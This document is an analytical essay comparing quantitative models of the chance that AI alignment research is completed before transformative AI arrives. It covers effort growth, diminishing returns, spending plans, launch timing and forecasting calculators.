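The other model, by contrast, assumes that existing work attracts more work, so effort grows exponentially. Anyone who raises the total done so far by 1% therefore also raises the total at every later date by 1%. Ord's essay gives the example of an hour of early movement building, which could well produce a hundred hours of work later.

With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase in effort adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the total is large or small. The arrival date therefore drops out, and the only remaining question is how large a percentage one unit of work adds. That depends on h, the work already done on each scenario:

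value of early work / value of late work = p(soon)/p(later) × h(later)/h(soon)

The medians give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so late work is worth about half as much again as early work.

Cotton-Barratt thought it probably unrealistic to assume that past work drives growth and that this growth continues until the end. He said both assumptions favour late work. He had designed the two models to err in opposite directions, so he expected the truth to lie between them. He concluded that the two kinds of work have broadly similar value, with neither ahead by several orders of magnitude, and that late-arrival work is useful mainly for the further work it attracts. He saw weak support for giving more attention to early arrival. People may also neglect it because nobody wants to spend 20 years on something that will probably look like a waste of time afterwards.

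The medians fit poorly with rapid growth in effort. AGI arriving at the midpoint of each period would come after 10 or 45 years. If late-arrival work starts with three times as much effort behind it and ends with ten times as much, effort grows only 3.3-fold during the extra 35 years, or about 3.4% a year. At the baseline example's 20% a year, effort would grow about 1,100-fold, and the direct value of early work would be roughly a thousand times that of late work. The respondents gave their resource estimates without discussion, so they had little chance to make their answers consistent. Still, a forecaster who expects fast growth should not reuse the 3.3 figure.

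*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough note from the research organisation Forethought, compares how much a given effort would achieve if AI research and development were fully automated at the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It leaves aside how likely each date is. Unlike the 2015 models, it includes the value of the future if AI systems do not take over. Two researchers estimated this value to be about 30 to 50% higher for 2035 than for 2027. To have more impact in the 2027 case, someone would therefore need to reduce takeover risk by 30 to 50% more than they could in the 2035 case.

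Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately meet this condition. Funders probably do not, because new projects and newly trained researchers take time to absorb large sums. This resembles the 2015 result, in which direct work favours early dates and growth favours later ones. However, Forethought acknowledges that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have given 2027 the highest value.

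### From marginal values to the completion probability

The figures 3.3 and 0.66 compare the value of a little extra work in two scenarios. Neither is a probability that the research will be finished, and no one can calculate P from them alone. They are related to P through its slope. If researchers add a small amount of effort x to the total at every date, the completion probability rises by about

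x × [p₁F′(E(t₁)) + p₂F′(E(t₂)) + …]

where F′ is the slope of F. For a log-uniform D, F′(E) is 1/(wE), where w is the log-width of the range, meaning the natural logarithm of its upper limit divided by its lower limit. In the baseline example, w is ln(1,000), or 6.9. Dividing the term for one date by the term for another cancels w and leaves the ratio of probabilities times the inverse ratio of efforts. This is the direct-value formula without the relevance factor.

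Because w cancels, the comparison cannot be used to estimate how likely success is. Raising the upper limit of D a hundredfold reduces P from 36% to 22% but leaves the relative value of work for each date unchanged. In an appendix, Cotton-Barratt allows the two problems to have different widths and notes that even widths of six and three orders of magnitude would change the result by only a factor of two.

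An arrival date can matter a lot for P but hardly matter for the value of extra work. The table compares its importance for each in the baseline example, where the same body of work applies to every date.

| Arrival | Probability | Share of P | Share of the gain from direct work | Share of the gain if the field grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 20% | 6% | 54% | 20% |
| 5 years | 30% | 20% | 34% | 30% |
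| 10 years | 30% | 34% | 11% | 30% |
| 20 years | 20% | 39% | 1% | 20% |

The 20-year case accounts for the largest part of P but only 1% of the gain from direct work, because one more researcher-year makes almost no difference to a total of 270,000. An extra 1,000 researcher-years today, with no effect on growth, would raise P by about 1.1 percentage points, more than half of it from the two-year case. If the same work made cumulative effort 50% higher at every date, P would rise by 5.9 points, with each date contributing in proportion to its probability.

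### Why the chance rises in a straight line

If D is log-uniform and effort grows exponentially, each year adds the same amount to the chance of completion, which makes P easy to estimate.

If total effort so far is z and grows at a continuous rate g, cumulative effort at date t is z e^(gt). With z as the lower limit of D,

F(E(t)) = ln(e^(gt)) / w = gt / w

so the chance rises by g/w a year. In the baseline example this is 0.2 / 6.9, or about 2.9 percentage points. The average of a straight line is its value at the average date, so P is g/w times the mean of T, whatever the shape of the timeline, as long as every date falls before effort reaches the upper limit of D.

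The baseline follows the rule only approximately, because its cumulative effort is 5,000 e^(0.2t) − 3,000 and not a pure exponential. Once the first term is much larger than 3,000, the chance of completion is close to

ln(2.5) / 6.9 + 0.029t

or 13% plus 2.9 points a year. The 2.5 is 5,000 divided by the lower limit of 2,000. This line gives 71% at 20 years, which matches the full calculation, and 42% at ten years, against 41%. At two years it gives 19% when the correct figure is 12%. The true curve starts at zero, rises steeply, and then joins the line.

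If transformative AI were certain to arrive at the timeline's mean of 8.9 years, P would be 37%, compared with 36% for the full timeline. The difference comes from the bend in the early years, which lowers the average P when arrival dates are spread around the mean. Even an extreme spread with the same mean, with half the probability at 2 years and half at 15.8, lowers P only to 35%.

So replacing T with its mean introduces little error here, unlike replacing D with its mean, because the chance of completion rises at an almost constant rate with the date. The forecaster has to average the dates, not the efforts, since averaging the efforts gave 51%. The median date is also a poor substitute, because any date from 5 to 10 years is a median, and the answer ranges from 24% to 41% depending on which one is used.

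### Late arrival and the limit at 100%

Cotton-Barratt had worked out in 2014 that the line must end after w/g years of continuous growth, when total effort reaches the upper limit of D. This takes 34.5 years for a log-width of 6.9 and growth of 20%. The baseline reaches that limit slightly earlier, at about 30 years, because it starts more steeply. From then on, the chance of completion is 100%.

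If the last 20% of the probability moves from 20 to 60 years, the mean arrival time almost doubles, from 8.9 to 16.9 years. Putting all the probability at the new mean gives a P of 62%, but the true figure is 42%. The chance of success in the late case rises by 29 points, from 71% to 100%. Because that case has only a 20% probability, the change adds only about 6 points to P.

Long timelines often have a thin tail stretching over centuries, which can make the mean useless. If one percentage point of the baseline's probability moves from 20 years to 1,000, the mean rises by almost ten years, while P rises by 0.3 percentage points. A simple correction is to count every date after 30 years as 30 before taking the mean. For the timeline with a 60-year case, this gives a mean of 10.9 years and an answer of 44%, close to the correct 42%.

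A forecaster must also decide how to treat the possibility that transformative AI never arrives. Leaving it out was reasonable for comparing two scenarios, but the choice affects P. Suppose the chance of no arrival is 10% and the baseline timeline applies otherwise. P is still 36% if it refers only to cases in which transformative AI arrives, but it is 42% if the forecaster counts the other cases as successes because the field would eventually finish.

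### Changing the timeline

Below the limit, an earlier timeline lowers P by roughly the amount the rule predicts. If the four dates have probabilities of 50, 30, 15 and 5%, the mean arrival time falls from 8.9 to 5 years and P falls to 23%, compared with 24% if arrival at five years is certain. Reversing the probabilities to 5, 15, 30 and 50% raises the mean to about 14 years and P to 52%.

The earlier timeline lowers P by 13 points for 3.9 years, or about 3.4 points a year. This is more than 2.9 points a year because the curve is steepest at the start. For the same reason, delaying all four dates of the baseline by one year raises P by 3.5 points. A one-year delay raises the chance of completion by 4.6 points if arrival was due in two years, and by 2.9 points if it was due in 20. These figures assume that the field keeps growing during the extra year. A delay caused by a collapse of interest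 in AI that also reduced safety funding would help less.

All of this assumes that D has the same distribution at every arrival date. Forethought gives reasons to doubt that. A very early arrival would probably involve systems like current ones, which may be unusually easy to align because they learn from human text and acquire a deep understanding of human values. But on short timelines, AI progress may also be faster after AI research is automated, which leaves less time to use weaker, trusted systems to control stronger ones. Forethought thinks the overall risk of a takeover is probably lower on longer timelines.

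Either effect would change the slope. Suppose the upper limit of D is 200,000 researcher-years if arrival is in two or five years, and stays at 2,000,000 for later dates. The chance of completion then rises from 12% to 17% at two years and from 24% to 36% at five, and P rises from 36% to 41%, even though the mean arrival date is unchanged.

### Changing the growth of effort

The next table keeps the baseline timeline and varies how fast yearly effort grows from its current 1,000 researcher-years.

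| Continuous growth | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 18% | 26% | 35% | 22% |
| 10% | 11% | 21% | 33% | 51% | 28% |
| 20% | 12% | 24% | 41% | 71% | 36% |
| 30% | 12% | 28% | 51% | 94% | 45% |

Growth in effort barely changes P if transformative AI arrives in two years, because the growth has too little time to compound. If it arrives in 20 years, growth raises P from one in three to near certainty. Growth therefore matters less for people with short timelines. With probabilities of 50, 30, 15 and 5% on the four dates, going from no growth to 30% growth raises P from 16% to 27%. That is 11 percentage points, compared with 23 in the baseline.

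Doubling the growth rate from 10 to 20% also doubles g/w, but P rises only from 28 to 36%. Much of the chance of success at the early dates comes from the work already done and the current yearly rate, which are the same in both cases. Raising growth from 20 to 30% has about the same effect on P as delaying every arrival date by two and a half years.

Forethought reports that the effective altruism community, which has supplied much of the funding and staff for AI safety, has historically grown by 10 to 25% a year. It considers a similar pace for the next 10 to 20 years not implausible, though the movement could also fade or lose its resources. If alignment effort grew at those rates, P would be between 28 and 38%. Reaching 38% would require the field to grow to more than 80 times its present size in 20 years.

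Growth may not stay steady for that long. Ord's essay for the Global Priorities Project describes movements that grow exponentially until they have recruited the people who are easiest to reach, and then level off. If the baseline field grows at 20% for ten years and then stays at about 7,400 researchers, the chance of finishing by year 20 falls from 71% to 58%, and P falls from 36% to 33%. If growth stops after only five years, P is still 30%, more than half the way from the no-growth figure to the baseline. Early growth has a large effect because the larger workforce contributes in every later year. After growth stops, each doubling of cumulative effort takes longer than the one before, so the chance of completion no longer rises in a straight line.

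## A 2022 spending model that contains the same integral

The calculations so far take the growth of effort as given and count every researcher-year equally. But funders can choose how fast a field grows, and doubling a budget rarely doubles the results. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models how much funders should spend each year if they want AGI to go well. The quantity it maximises is almost the same integral as the completion probability, P, so the model also shows how P changes when extra effort brings less than proportional progress.

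### The simplified system

The full model has about 40 inputs, but users can switch most of its features off. Three equations remain:

dM/dt = rM − x

dR/dt = x^η

U = ∫ f(t) × 1 / (1 + e^(−s(R(t) − m))) dt

The first equation describes a fund of money, M, which earns a return r and shrinks by the funder's spending, x. The second turns spending into a stock of research, R. If the exponent η is below 1, each extra dollar spent in a given year adds less research than the one before. The third defines U. For any fixed spending plan, U is the completion probability with R in place of cumulative effort and an S-shaped curve in place of F.

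In Cook and Corlouer's example, the funder starts with $4 billion and earns 10% a year, and η is 0.3. With money counted in millions, spending only the interest, $400 million a year, adds 400^0.3, or 6.0, units of research a year. Spending twice as much adds 7.4 units a year but eventually empties the fund. Saving allows more research later, at the risk that AGI arrives first. Cook and Corlouer search for the best plan numerically, using optimal control theory, the mathematics of steering a system over time.

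### The S-curve as a distribution of required research

The S-curve in the third equation is a logistic function. It rises from 0 to 1 as research grows, which makes it a cumulative distribution function for the amount of research that success requires. When R equals m, the exponent is zero and the function equals one half, so m is the median of the required research. The parameter s sets how tightly the probability clusters around m. In their description of the full model, Cook and Corlouer leave out the inverse and print the function as 1 + e^(−s(…)), which cannot be a probability because it is always above 1 and falls as research grows.

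Users set the curve by entering s and the chance of success if AGI arrived this year. Cook and Corlouer use chances of 25%, 10% and 4% for their easy, medium and hard cases, with s at 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The midpoint is then 5.5, 22 or 64 units beyond the current stock. If research alone were enough, a funder producing 6.0 units a year would reach the midpoint in about 1, 4 or 11 years.

A 10% chance of success today is consistent with this model because nobody finds out whether the existing research is enough until AGI arrives. The earlier derivations, by contrast, ruled out every value of D below the effort already spent.

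The logistic distribution is symmetric, and its tails shrink exponentially. In the medium case, 22 more units raise the chance of success from 10% to 50%, and another 22 raise it to 90%. Under the baseline's log-uniform distribution, each of these increases in the chance of success requires multiplying total effort by 16. In the next table, D has a logistic distribution with the baseline's median of 63,000 researcher-years and 10th percentile of 4,000. As with the lognormal earlier, the part below 2,000 is removed and the rest is rescaled.

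| Distribution of D | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | 12% | 24% | 41% | 71% | 36% |
| Logistic | 1% | 3% | 18% | nearly 100% | 26% |
| Logistic in the logarithm of effort | 5% | 14% | 34% | 74% | 30% |

The logistic is much like the uniform distribution with the same median. Success is very unlikely in the first ten years and almost certain after twenty, and the 20-year date contributes 20 of the 26 points. The logistic gives less than one chance in a billion that D is more than ten times its median, compared with one in six under the log-uniform. A forecaster who is unsure of D's order of magnitude should not use it as it stands. Applying the same curve to the logarithm of effort solves most of the problem and gives nearly the same P as the lognormal.

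### Diminishing returns within a year

Cook and Corlouer guess that η is 0.3. At that value, doubling a year's spending produces 23% more research, and multiplying it by ten produces about twice as much. A budget of $100 million therefore produces five times as much research if it is spread evenly over ten years as it does if it is spent in one.

The exponent η makes effort count for less when it happens all at once. This effect is separate from the diminishing returns in a log-uniform D, which depend only on total effort. At an η of 0.3, a thousand people working for one year achieve as much as one person working for about eight years.

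The guess is about money, and Cook later pointed out that the model doesn't include labour. Applying the guess to the number of researchers is an extra assumption, though the reasons are similar, since a large field duplicates work and runs short of good projects and supervisors.

To apply it to the baseline example, suppose that the field now makes 1,000 units of progress a year and has 2,000 units behind it, and let D range from 2,000 to 2,000,000 of these units. The workforce still grows at 20% a year, but progress per year grows at only 0.3 × 20 = 6%. Total progress by date t is

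2,000 + 16,667 (e^(0.06t) − 1)

This comes to about 40,700 units after 20 years, compared with 270,000 researcher-years in the original calculation, and P falls from 36% to 26%. In the long run, the chance of completion rises by 0.9 percentage points a year instead of 2.9.

Cook and Corlouer's 90% range for η is 0.1 to 0.6, which gives a P of 23 to 30%. The lower figure is barely above the 22% for a field that never grows, because with strongly diminishing returns, recruitment adds little and nearly all the progress comes from the passage of time.

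The calculation does not adjust the 2,000 units of past work, although small early teams should also have been more productive per person. Cook and Corlouer treat the past and the future alike by calculating today's stock of research from a record of past spending. In the baseline, a total of 2,000 researcher-years and a current rate of 1,000 a year would fit past growth of 50% a year. With an η of 0.3, the same history amounts to about 6,700 units, measured at today's productivity per person. If D starts at 6,700 and still spans a factor of 1,000, P is only 14%, because each future year adds a smaller percentage to the total.

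The right version depends on where the range for D came from. Person-years spent on the Apollo programme, for example, already include duplicated work and time lost to coordination. A forecaster who bases D on such projects and then applies η only to alignment work counts those losses twice and gets a P that is too low.

### Research that builds on itself or goes out of date

In the full model, the equation for research has two more terms:

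dR/dt = x^η R^α + λR

The number α describes how existing research affects the cost of further research. If α is positive, research gets cheaper as more of it accumulates, perhaps because researchers have broken the problem into parts that many people can work on. If α is negative, research gets more expensive, as when progress depends on a few problems that only a few people can solve, or newcomers need years to catch up. Cook and Corlouer didn't know which effect was stronger, so they set α to zero with a 90% range from −1.5 to 1.

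If the workforce grows at a steady rate g and α is below 1, the stock of research eventually grows at ηg/(1 − α) a year. In the baseline, this rate is 6% when α is zero, 4% when α is −0.5 and 12% when α is 0.5.

The number λ is the rate at which research loses relevance. Cook and Corlouer guessed that between 1 and 30% of then-current research on language models would still be useful if AGI did not come until 2050. They chose a λ of −0.03, a loss of about 3% a year, which seems optimistic given their own guess. They spread the loss over 38 years, although 2050 was 28 years away when they wrote. Over 28 years, their guess implies losses of about 4 to 16% a year.

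| Conversion of effort into progress | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 12% | 24% | 41% | 71% | 36% |
| η = 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 44% | 26% |
| η = 0.3, research gets dearer (α = −0.5) | 9% | 16% | 23% | 33% | 20% |
| η = 0.3, research gets cheaper (α = 0.5) | 12% | 26% | 43% | 69% | 37% |
| η = 0.3, 3% a year goes out of date | 10% | 18% | 28% | 40% | 24% |
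| η = 0.3, 10% a year goes out of date | 8% | 16% | 23% | 33% | 20% |

If research gets cheaper as it accumulates, this can fully offset diminishing returns. An α of 0.5 is well inside Cook and Corlouer's range, so their inputs don't show that the plain researcher-year count is too optimistic. The choice of conversion also makes little difference if transformative AI arrives early. Every row is between 8 and 12% at two years, but the rows range from 33 to 71% at 20 years.

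If research can go out of date, "cumulative effort" is a stock that needs upkeep rather than a running total, and it would shrink if the field stopped work.

### Influence and last-minute spending

Good research does not help if AI developers ignore it. Cook and Corlouer therefore add a second stock, influence, which is the degree of control funders have over how AGI is developed, through personal connections or policy. They expect influence to be harder to accumulate than research, and guess an η of 0.2. In their model, the stock halves in under three years without further spending. Competition also makes influence more expensive. They estimate that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and that it will eventually buy 2% as much.

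A formula from economics combines research and influence into "preparedness", which replaces R in the S-curve:

S = (γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here γ sets the relative importance of research, and ρ sets how well one stock can substitute for the other. Suppose research and influence have equal weight and start at the same level, and research then quadruples while influence stays the same. Preparedness rises 2.5-fold if they are perfect substitutes (ρ = 1), 2.1-fold at Cook and Corlouer's choice of ρ = 0.3, and only 7% if they are very poor substitutes (ρ = −10).

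When the model includes influence, U is the chance that AGI goes well, which is a different event from alignment research being finished. A forecaster who wants P has to set γ to 1, which removes influence.

The remaining feature is a "fire alarm", a warning of exactly when AGI will arrive, which lets funders spend part of their savings in the time left. Savings then count towards preparedness. Cook and Corlouer leave the alarm out of their main results, but in a separate test, spending 10% of the fund over the last six months raised U by 36%, and spending 20% over the last year raised it by 56%.

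These two figures deserve little weight, because the comparison between spending before and after the warning depends on the unit of money. For research, η is 0.3 before the warning and 0.05 afterwards. Ignoring the effect of the existing stock, $100 million a year gives 4.0 units of research before the warning and 1.3 after if money is counted in millions, so early spending looks three times as productive. If money is counted in thousands, the same sum gives 31.6 and 1.8, a ratio of 18.

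### Results and their limits

Cook and Corlouer describe a timeline with two points, such as a 50% chance of AGI by 2040 and 75% by 2060, and fit a lognormal distribution through them. The resulting curve depends on which points they choose. At the time, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 25% chance by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 75% by 2072, but a lognormal fitted to the first two points reaches 75% in the early 2060s. A lognormal also gives little probability to the first few years, where a short timeline would have much of its probability.

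The best plans spent between about 5 and 35% of the fund a year in the 2020s, with the highest rate in the hard case with a median arrival in 2030. Actual spending was estimated at no more than 3%. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best plan raised U by 39% in the medium case with a 2030 median, but by less than 2% in the hard case with a 2050 median. The recommendation depends on the model. In another spending model, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best rate stays at or below 5% a year even on an aggressive timeline.

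For the completion probability, the most informative result is what happened when they varied the starting money.

| Starting money | U with the best plan |
|---|---|
| $40 million | 0.044 |
| $400 million | 0.092 |
| $2 billion | 0.219 |
| $4 billion | 0.317 |
| $6 billion | 0.386 |
| $40 billion | 0.668 |

Multiplying the starting budget by ten roughly doubles U, from 0.317 to 0.668. These values understate the probability of success because Cook and Corlouer discount later successes by 2% a year to allow for other catastrophes, so a success in 2100 counts 21% as much as one today. Successive tenfold increases in money add 0.05, 0.23 and 0.35 to U, as the funder moves from the flat left end of the S-curve to its steep middle.

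The $4 billion was a rough figure, based on an estimate that people in the effective altruism community had $32.3 billion in total. That estimate included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed less than a month after Cook and Corlouer published. If the collapse had halved the money for AI safety, U would be 0.219 according to their table.

Small errors in the timeline matter little for the spending plan. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used the same model to compare a timeline with a median of 2027 and one with a median of 2039. Someone who went from being nearly certain of the later timeline to being nearly certain of the earlier one could raise U by about 40% by changing their plan to match. When belief shifted between the two by less than ten percentage points, changing the plan brought little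 or no gain. But the estimate of P still changes in proportion to the shift. With effort fixed, moving ten percentage points of belief from the baseline timeline to the earlier one with a mean of five years lowers P by 1.3 points.

Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is probably that it omits outside research. Their stock grows only through the funder's own spending, while P depends on everyone's work, including universities'. They note that if outsiders do a lot, the funder's plan hardly matters. They also treat AI capabilities and safety research as independent, although better AI could speed up the research and heavy safety spending could draw more investment into AI. The model keeps returns to spending constant over time, and its search for the best plan can miss it. Cook estimated the parameters and reports spending at least five minutes on each and "sometimes no more".

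P is also limited because users are supposed to enter their chance of success only for worlds where safety work can make a difference. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 10% chance of going well whatever anyone does, a 40% chance of going badly whatever anyone does, and a 50% chance of depending on safety work. If P is 40% in that last case, the overall chance of success is 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 30%. The best spending plan doesn't change, because it depends only on the worlds where spending can change the outcome.

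### Safety progress as a function of time

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, ties progress to the calendar instead of to spending. He asks when people should launch superintelligence if the aim is to maximise the life expectancy of everyone now alive, so his launch date is a choice and not an uncertain event. Waiting makes a launch safer, but meanwhile people keep dying of other causes. In his basic model, the probability that a launch at date t ends in catastrophe is

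p₀ e^(−rt)

where p₀ is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, his formula recommends launching after 8.8 years, when the remaining risk is 32%.

Bostrom's curve contains neither effort nor D, but the calculation of P can produce the same curve. If D has a Pareto distribution with shape α and total effort grows at a steady rate g, the probability that the work is unfinished at date t is e^(−αgt). This is Bostrom's curve with p₀ = 100% and r = αg. For example, if α is 0.2 and total effort grows 20% a year, r is 4% a year. On this reading, risk falls steadily only if the field keeps growing exponentially.

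Bostrom then lets the rate of progress vary. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its precursors, so he assumes moderate progress. Once developers have a deployable system, he expects a "safety windfall", because researchers can examine the real system and use its abilities in their own work. He assumes very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about a year, roughly the pre-AGI pace for several years, and very slow progress after that. The only similar feature in Cook and Corlouer's model is the fire alarm, where they expect very low returns to research spending.

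If Bostrom is right, P depends heavily on whether T is the date when AGI becomes possible or the date when someone deploys it. If developers pause between the two dates, and the pause halves the remaining chance of failure at every date in the baseline, P rises from 36% to 68%, whereas a year of ordinary work adds 3.5 points. However, Bostrom's rates are assumptions, and developers may not have time for the pause. He observes that any company's lead over its rivals is a few months.

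Bostrom also considers what developers could learn from tests. In this version nobody knows the system's initial risk, which is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99%. Developers run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20%, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. At the first test the average risk is 40%. A pass lowers it to 24%, and a failure raises it to 64%. Such tests separate very dangerous systems from the rest, but he notes that they usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

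## Two calculators that compare a solution date with an arrival date

In Bostrom's model, safety progress depends on the date rather than on effort. A forecaster can go further and guess the date on which researchers will solve alignment, then estimate the probability that it comes before AGI arrives. This doesn't require separate estimates of the required effort, D, or cumulative effort, E(t).

### From required effort to a solution date

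Let S be the solution date, and let G(t) be the probability that S falls on or before date t. The completion probability is then

P = Pr(S ≤ T) = ∫ f(t) G(t) dt

Researchers have solved alignment by date t if and only if their cumulative effort has reached D by then, so G(t) equals F(E(t)). Substituting this gives back the original formula. In the baseline example, the median solution date is about 13 years from now, and P is still 36%.

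Dates have some advantages over researcher-years. Histories of science usually record when someone solved a problem but rarely how much work it took. Elapsed time also includes the delays from duplicated work and from problems that researchers can't split up, so a forecaster who starts from dates doesn't need to correct for them separately.

The disadvantage is that G combines two beliefs that a forecaster may need to keep separate. A forecaster can expect an early solution date because they think alignment is easy or because they expect a large workforce to tackle it. Suppose two forecasters share the baseline beliefs about the solution date. One expects the field to grow at 20% a year, as in the baseline. The other expects it to stay at 1,000 researchers but reaches the same dates because they think alignment needs much less work.

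| | Growing field | Constant field |
|---|---|---|
| Median of D (researcher-years) | 63,000 | 15,000 |
| Largest possible D | 2,000,000 | 32,000 |
| P | 36% | 36% |
| P if the workforce is twice as large from now on | 45% | 58% |

Doubling the constant field lets researchers do 20 years of work in ten. Doubling the growing field saves at most three and a half years, because the field would have doubled in that time anyway. A funder who knew only the solution dates could not tell whether doubling the workforce would add 9 or 22 points to P.

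### Apart Research's estimate

The AI safety organisation Apart Research made this kind of calculation in a 2022 post. Its solution date came from a gathering of fourteen people in London, who drew their AGI timelines on a whiteboard and then their expected dates for solving alignment. Very few had ever thought about the second question, and the few who answered settled on about 15 years, or 2037.

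Apart turned this into a normal distribution with a median of 2037 and a standard deviation of 10 years. It then drew solution dates from this distribution and AGI dates from a Metaculus forecast. The solution came first in 58.73% of the draws.

The inputs are far too imprecise to justify two decimal places. If AGI were certain to arrive in 2037, moving the median solution date five years earlier would raise the answer from 50% to 69%, and moving it five years later would lower it to 31%. The post describes the curve as illustrative. When a reader asked how to interpret the results, a co-author called the estimate naive, said it would need a much broader range of opinions, and didn't expect the true distribution to be normal.

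A normal distribution has no lower limit, and 2022 is 1.5 standard deviations before the mean of 2037. The curve therefore gives a probability of about 6.7% that a solution was found before 2022, the year Apart published the curve. Cook and Corlouer's model also allows some chance that existing research is enough. But people who say that a solution is 15 years away probably don't mean that it may already exist.

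Deleting the part before 2022 and rescaling the rest lowers 58.73% to about 56% for any timeline that starts after that date. The error matters more when AGI may arrive soon. With Apart's curve and the baseline timeline counted from 2022, the correction lowers P from 30% to 25%. It also lowers the chance of a solution within two years from 10% to 3%.

The curve's shape is more reasonable if effort is growing than if it is constant. If effort grows at 20% a year, ten more years multiply it by 7.4, so a normal distribution of dates corresponds to a lognormal distribution of D in which one standard deviation is a factor of 7.4, compared with 8.6 for the baseline's lognormal. With a constant field of 1,000 researchers, the same curve would imply a median D of 17,000 researcher-years with a standard deviation of only 10,000, which would be a very confident claim about D. Apart's post doesn't specify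 which of these beliefs the 2037 figure represents.

One reader suggested basing the solution date on how long comparable research had taken, using old proposals to funders such as DARPA, the American defence research agency. The reader acknowledged that a single grant is more like one part of alignment than the whole field. Apart replied that it was already planning to study how long mathematical problems had taken to solve.

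### What "weak" AGI does to the answer

Apart's formula uses the Metaculus forecast for "weak" AGI. *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* defines this as a single software system that can pass a version of the Turing test, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The question's text describes these tests as "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than an alternative test of parity with humans. A system could pass them all without being transformative.

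Using weak AGI as the deadline therefore makes P too low. It counts a solution as late if researchers find it after a system passes these tests but before any system is transformative. In 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a median date of September 2027 for weak AGI and November 2030 for a stricter standard of general AI. Apart's original curve gives an 18% chance of a solution by the first date and a 27% chance by the second.

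The weak-AGI forecast also moved quickly in 2022. According to Metaculus' *AI safety and timelines*, an essay written for a forecasting contest, the median fell from 2043 while the author was writing and stood at 2037 on 10 April. The blog post *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022) recorded the later changes. The table shows what Apart's curve would give if AGI arrived exactly on each median date.

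| Date of the weak-AGI forecast | Median arrival | Chance of a solution by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10 April 2022 | 2037 | 50% |
| 21 April 2022 | January 2032 | 31% |
| 3 July 2022 | March 2029 | 22% |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | 18% |

The full calculation gives a higher figure than the last column if the timeline has a long tail of late dates, but 58.73% is still hard to reconcile with the forecasts from summer 2022 onwards. With a median of March 2029, the highest possible answer is 61%, which requires a 50% chance of arrival in March 2029 and a 50% chance of arrival so late that a solution is certain by then. A less extreme timeline, with equal chances of arrival in 2025, 2028, 2031 and 2045, gives 34%.

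The published figure fits a later timeline much better. That same autumn, Cook and Corlouer quoted a Metaculus forecast with a median of 2040. If the probability is spread evenly between the dates they gave, Apart's curve gives about 62%. Apart may have used the forecast for the harder standard, or an older version of the weak-AGI forecast. Using the weak-AGI forecast of July 2022 would probably have changed the conclusion from "more likely than not" to "probably not".

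Metaculus forecasters have also estimated this probability directly, and in April 2022 they gave a 10% chance that researchers would solve the control problem before the first AGI. The control problem can be solved by alignment or by other methods, such as restricting what an AI can do, so it should be no harder than alignment alone. If AGI were certain to arrive in 2037, Apart's curve would need a median of about 2050 to give the same 10%. On the Metaculus question *Will the control problem be solved*, which is specifically about weak AGI, 212 forecasters gave a median of 1% and a mean of 4.5%.

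These forecasters may have had a stricter standard of "solved" in mind than the people in London. Apart proposed a testable standard, under which 15 safety experts would judge whether a proposed solution would make transformative AI good for humanity, and the solution would pass if their average confidence exceeded a set level, such as 75% or 95%. Without an agreed standard, a solution date of 2037 does not necessarily conflict with a 10% chance of success by 2037.

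### From a solution date to a probability of doom

Apart also used its curve to adjust estimates of the probability that AGI causes a catastrophe. It averaged the estimates of 24 people, which ranged from 0.00002% to 90%, and got 28.73%. It then assumed that a solution would have a 90% chance of working. For AGI arriving at date t, the adjusted probability is

28.73% × (1 − 0.9 × G(t))

Averaged over the arrival dates behind the 58.73% figure, this comes to about 13.5%, less than half the original estimate.

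The adjustment probably counts alignment research twice. Someone who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe has usually already considered the chance that researchers will solve alignment first. Apart acknowledged in a footnote that many of the estimates assume some safety work, though the people who give them seldom say so. If an estimate already includes the chance of a solution, reducing it again is unjustified.

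### A calculator for one person's contribution

An online calculator avoids this double counting by having users enter the danger of AGI *without* any progress on safety. It is meant to estimate how much one person's career would improve humanity's chance of survival. Its author, who posts as frib, explains the mathematics in *The impact you might have working on AI safety*.

Users enter a probability density f(t) for the date AGI arrives and the probability k that AGI kills everyone if nobody has solved alignment. Multiplying the two gives a density for dangerous AGI, q(t) = k f(t). Users also enter a density for the solution date, which can integrate to less than one because alignment may be impossible to solve. "Solved" means that a technical solution exists and is cheap enough for every developer to use, which is a stricter condition than the research being finished.

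The probability of doom is the chance that dangerous AGI arrives while alignment is unsolved:

d = ∫ q(t) (1 − G(t)) dt

If AGI is certain to arrive, d is k × (1 − P). The calculator makes explicit the extra assumption needed to get from unfinished research to catastrophe. Like Apart's calculation, it treats the two dates as independent.

The model ignores everything after 2100. This cutoff doesn't matter for solution dates, because a solution after 2100 would come too late for any AGI the model counts. But the model counts a world without AGI by 2100 as safe, so a user who gives a 20% chance to AGI arriving after 2100 will get a lower probability of doom than one who is sure it will arrive by then, even if they agree about everything else.

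frib models a person's work as speeding up the clock for alignment research. If someone increases its speed by a fraction s, each year of their career counts as 1 + s years of progress. The chance of a solution by date t becomes G(u(t)), where u(t) is the time on this clock. When the career ends, the clock returns to normal speed but keeps the time it gained.

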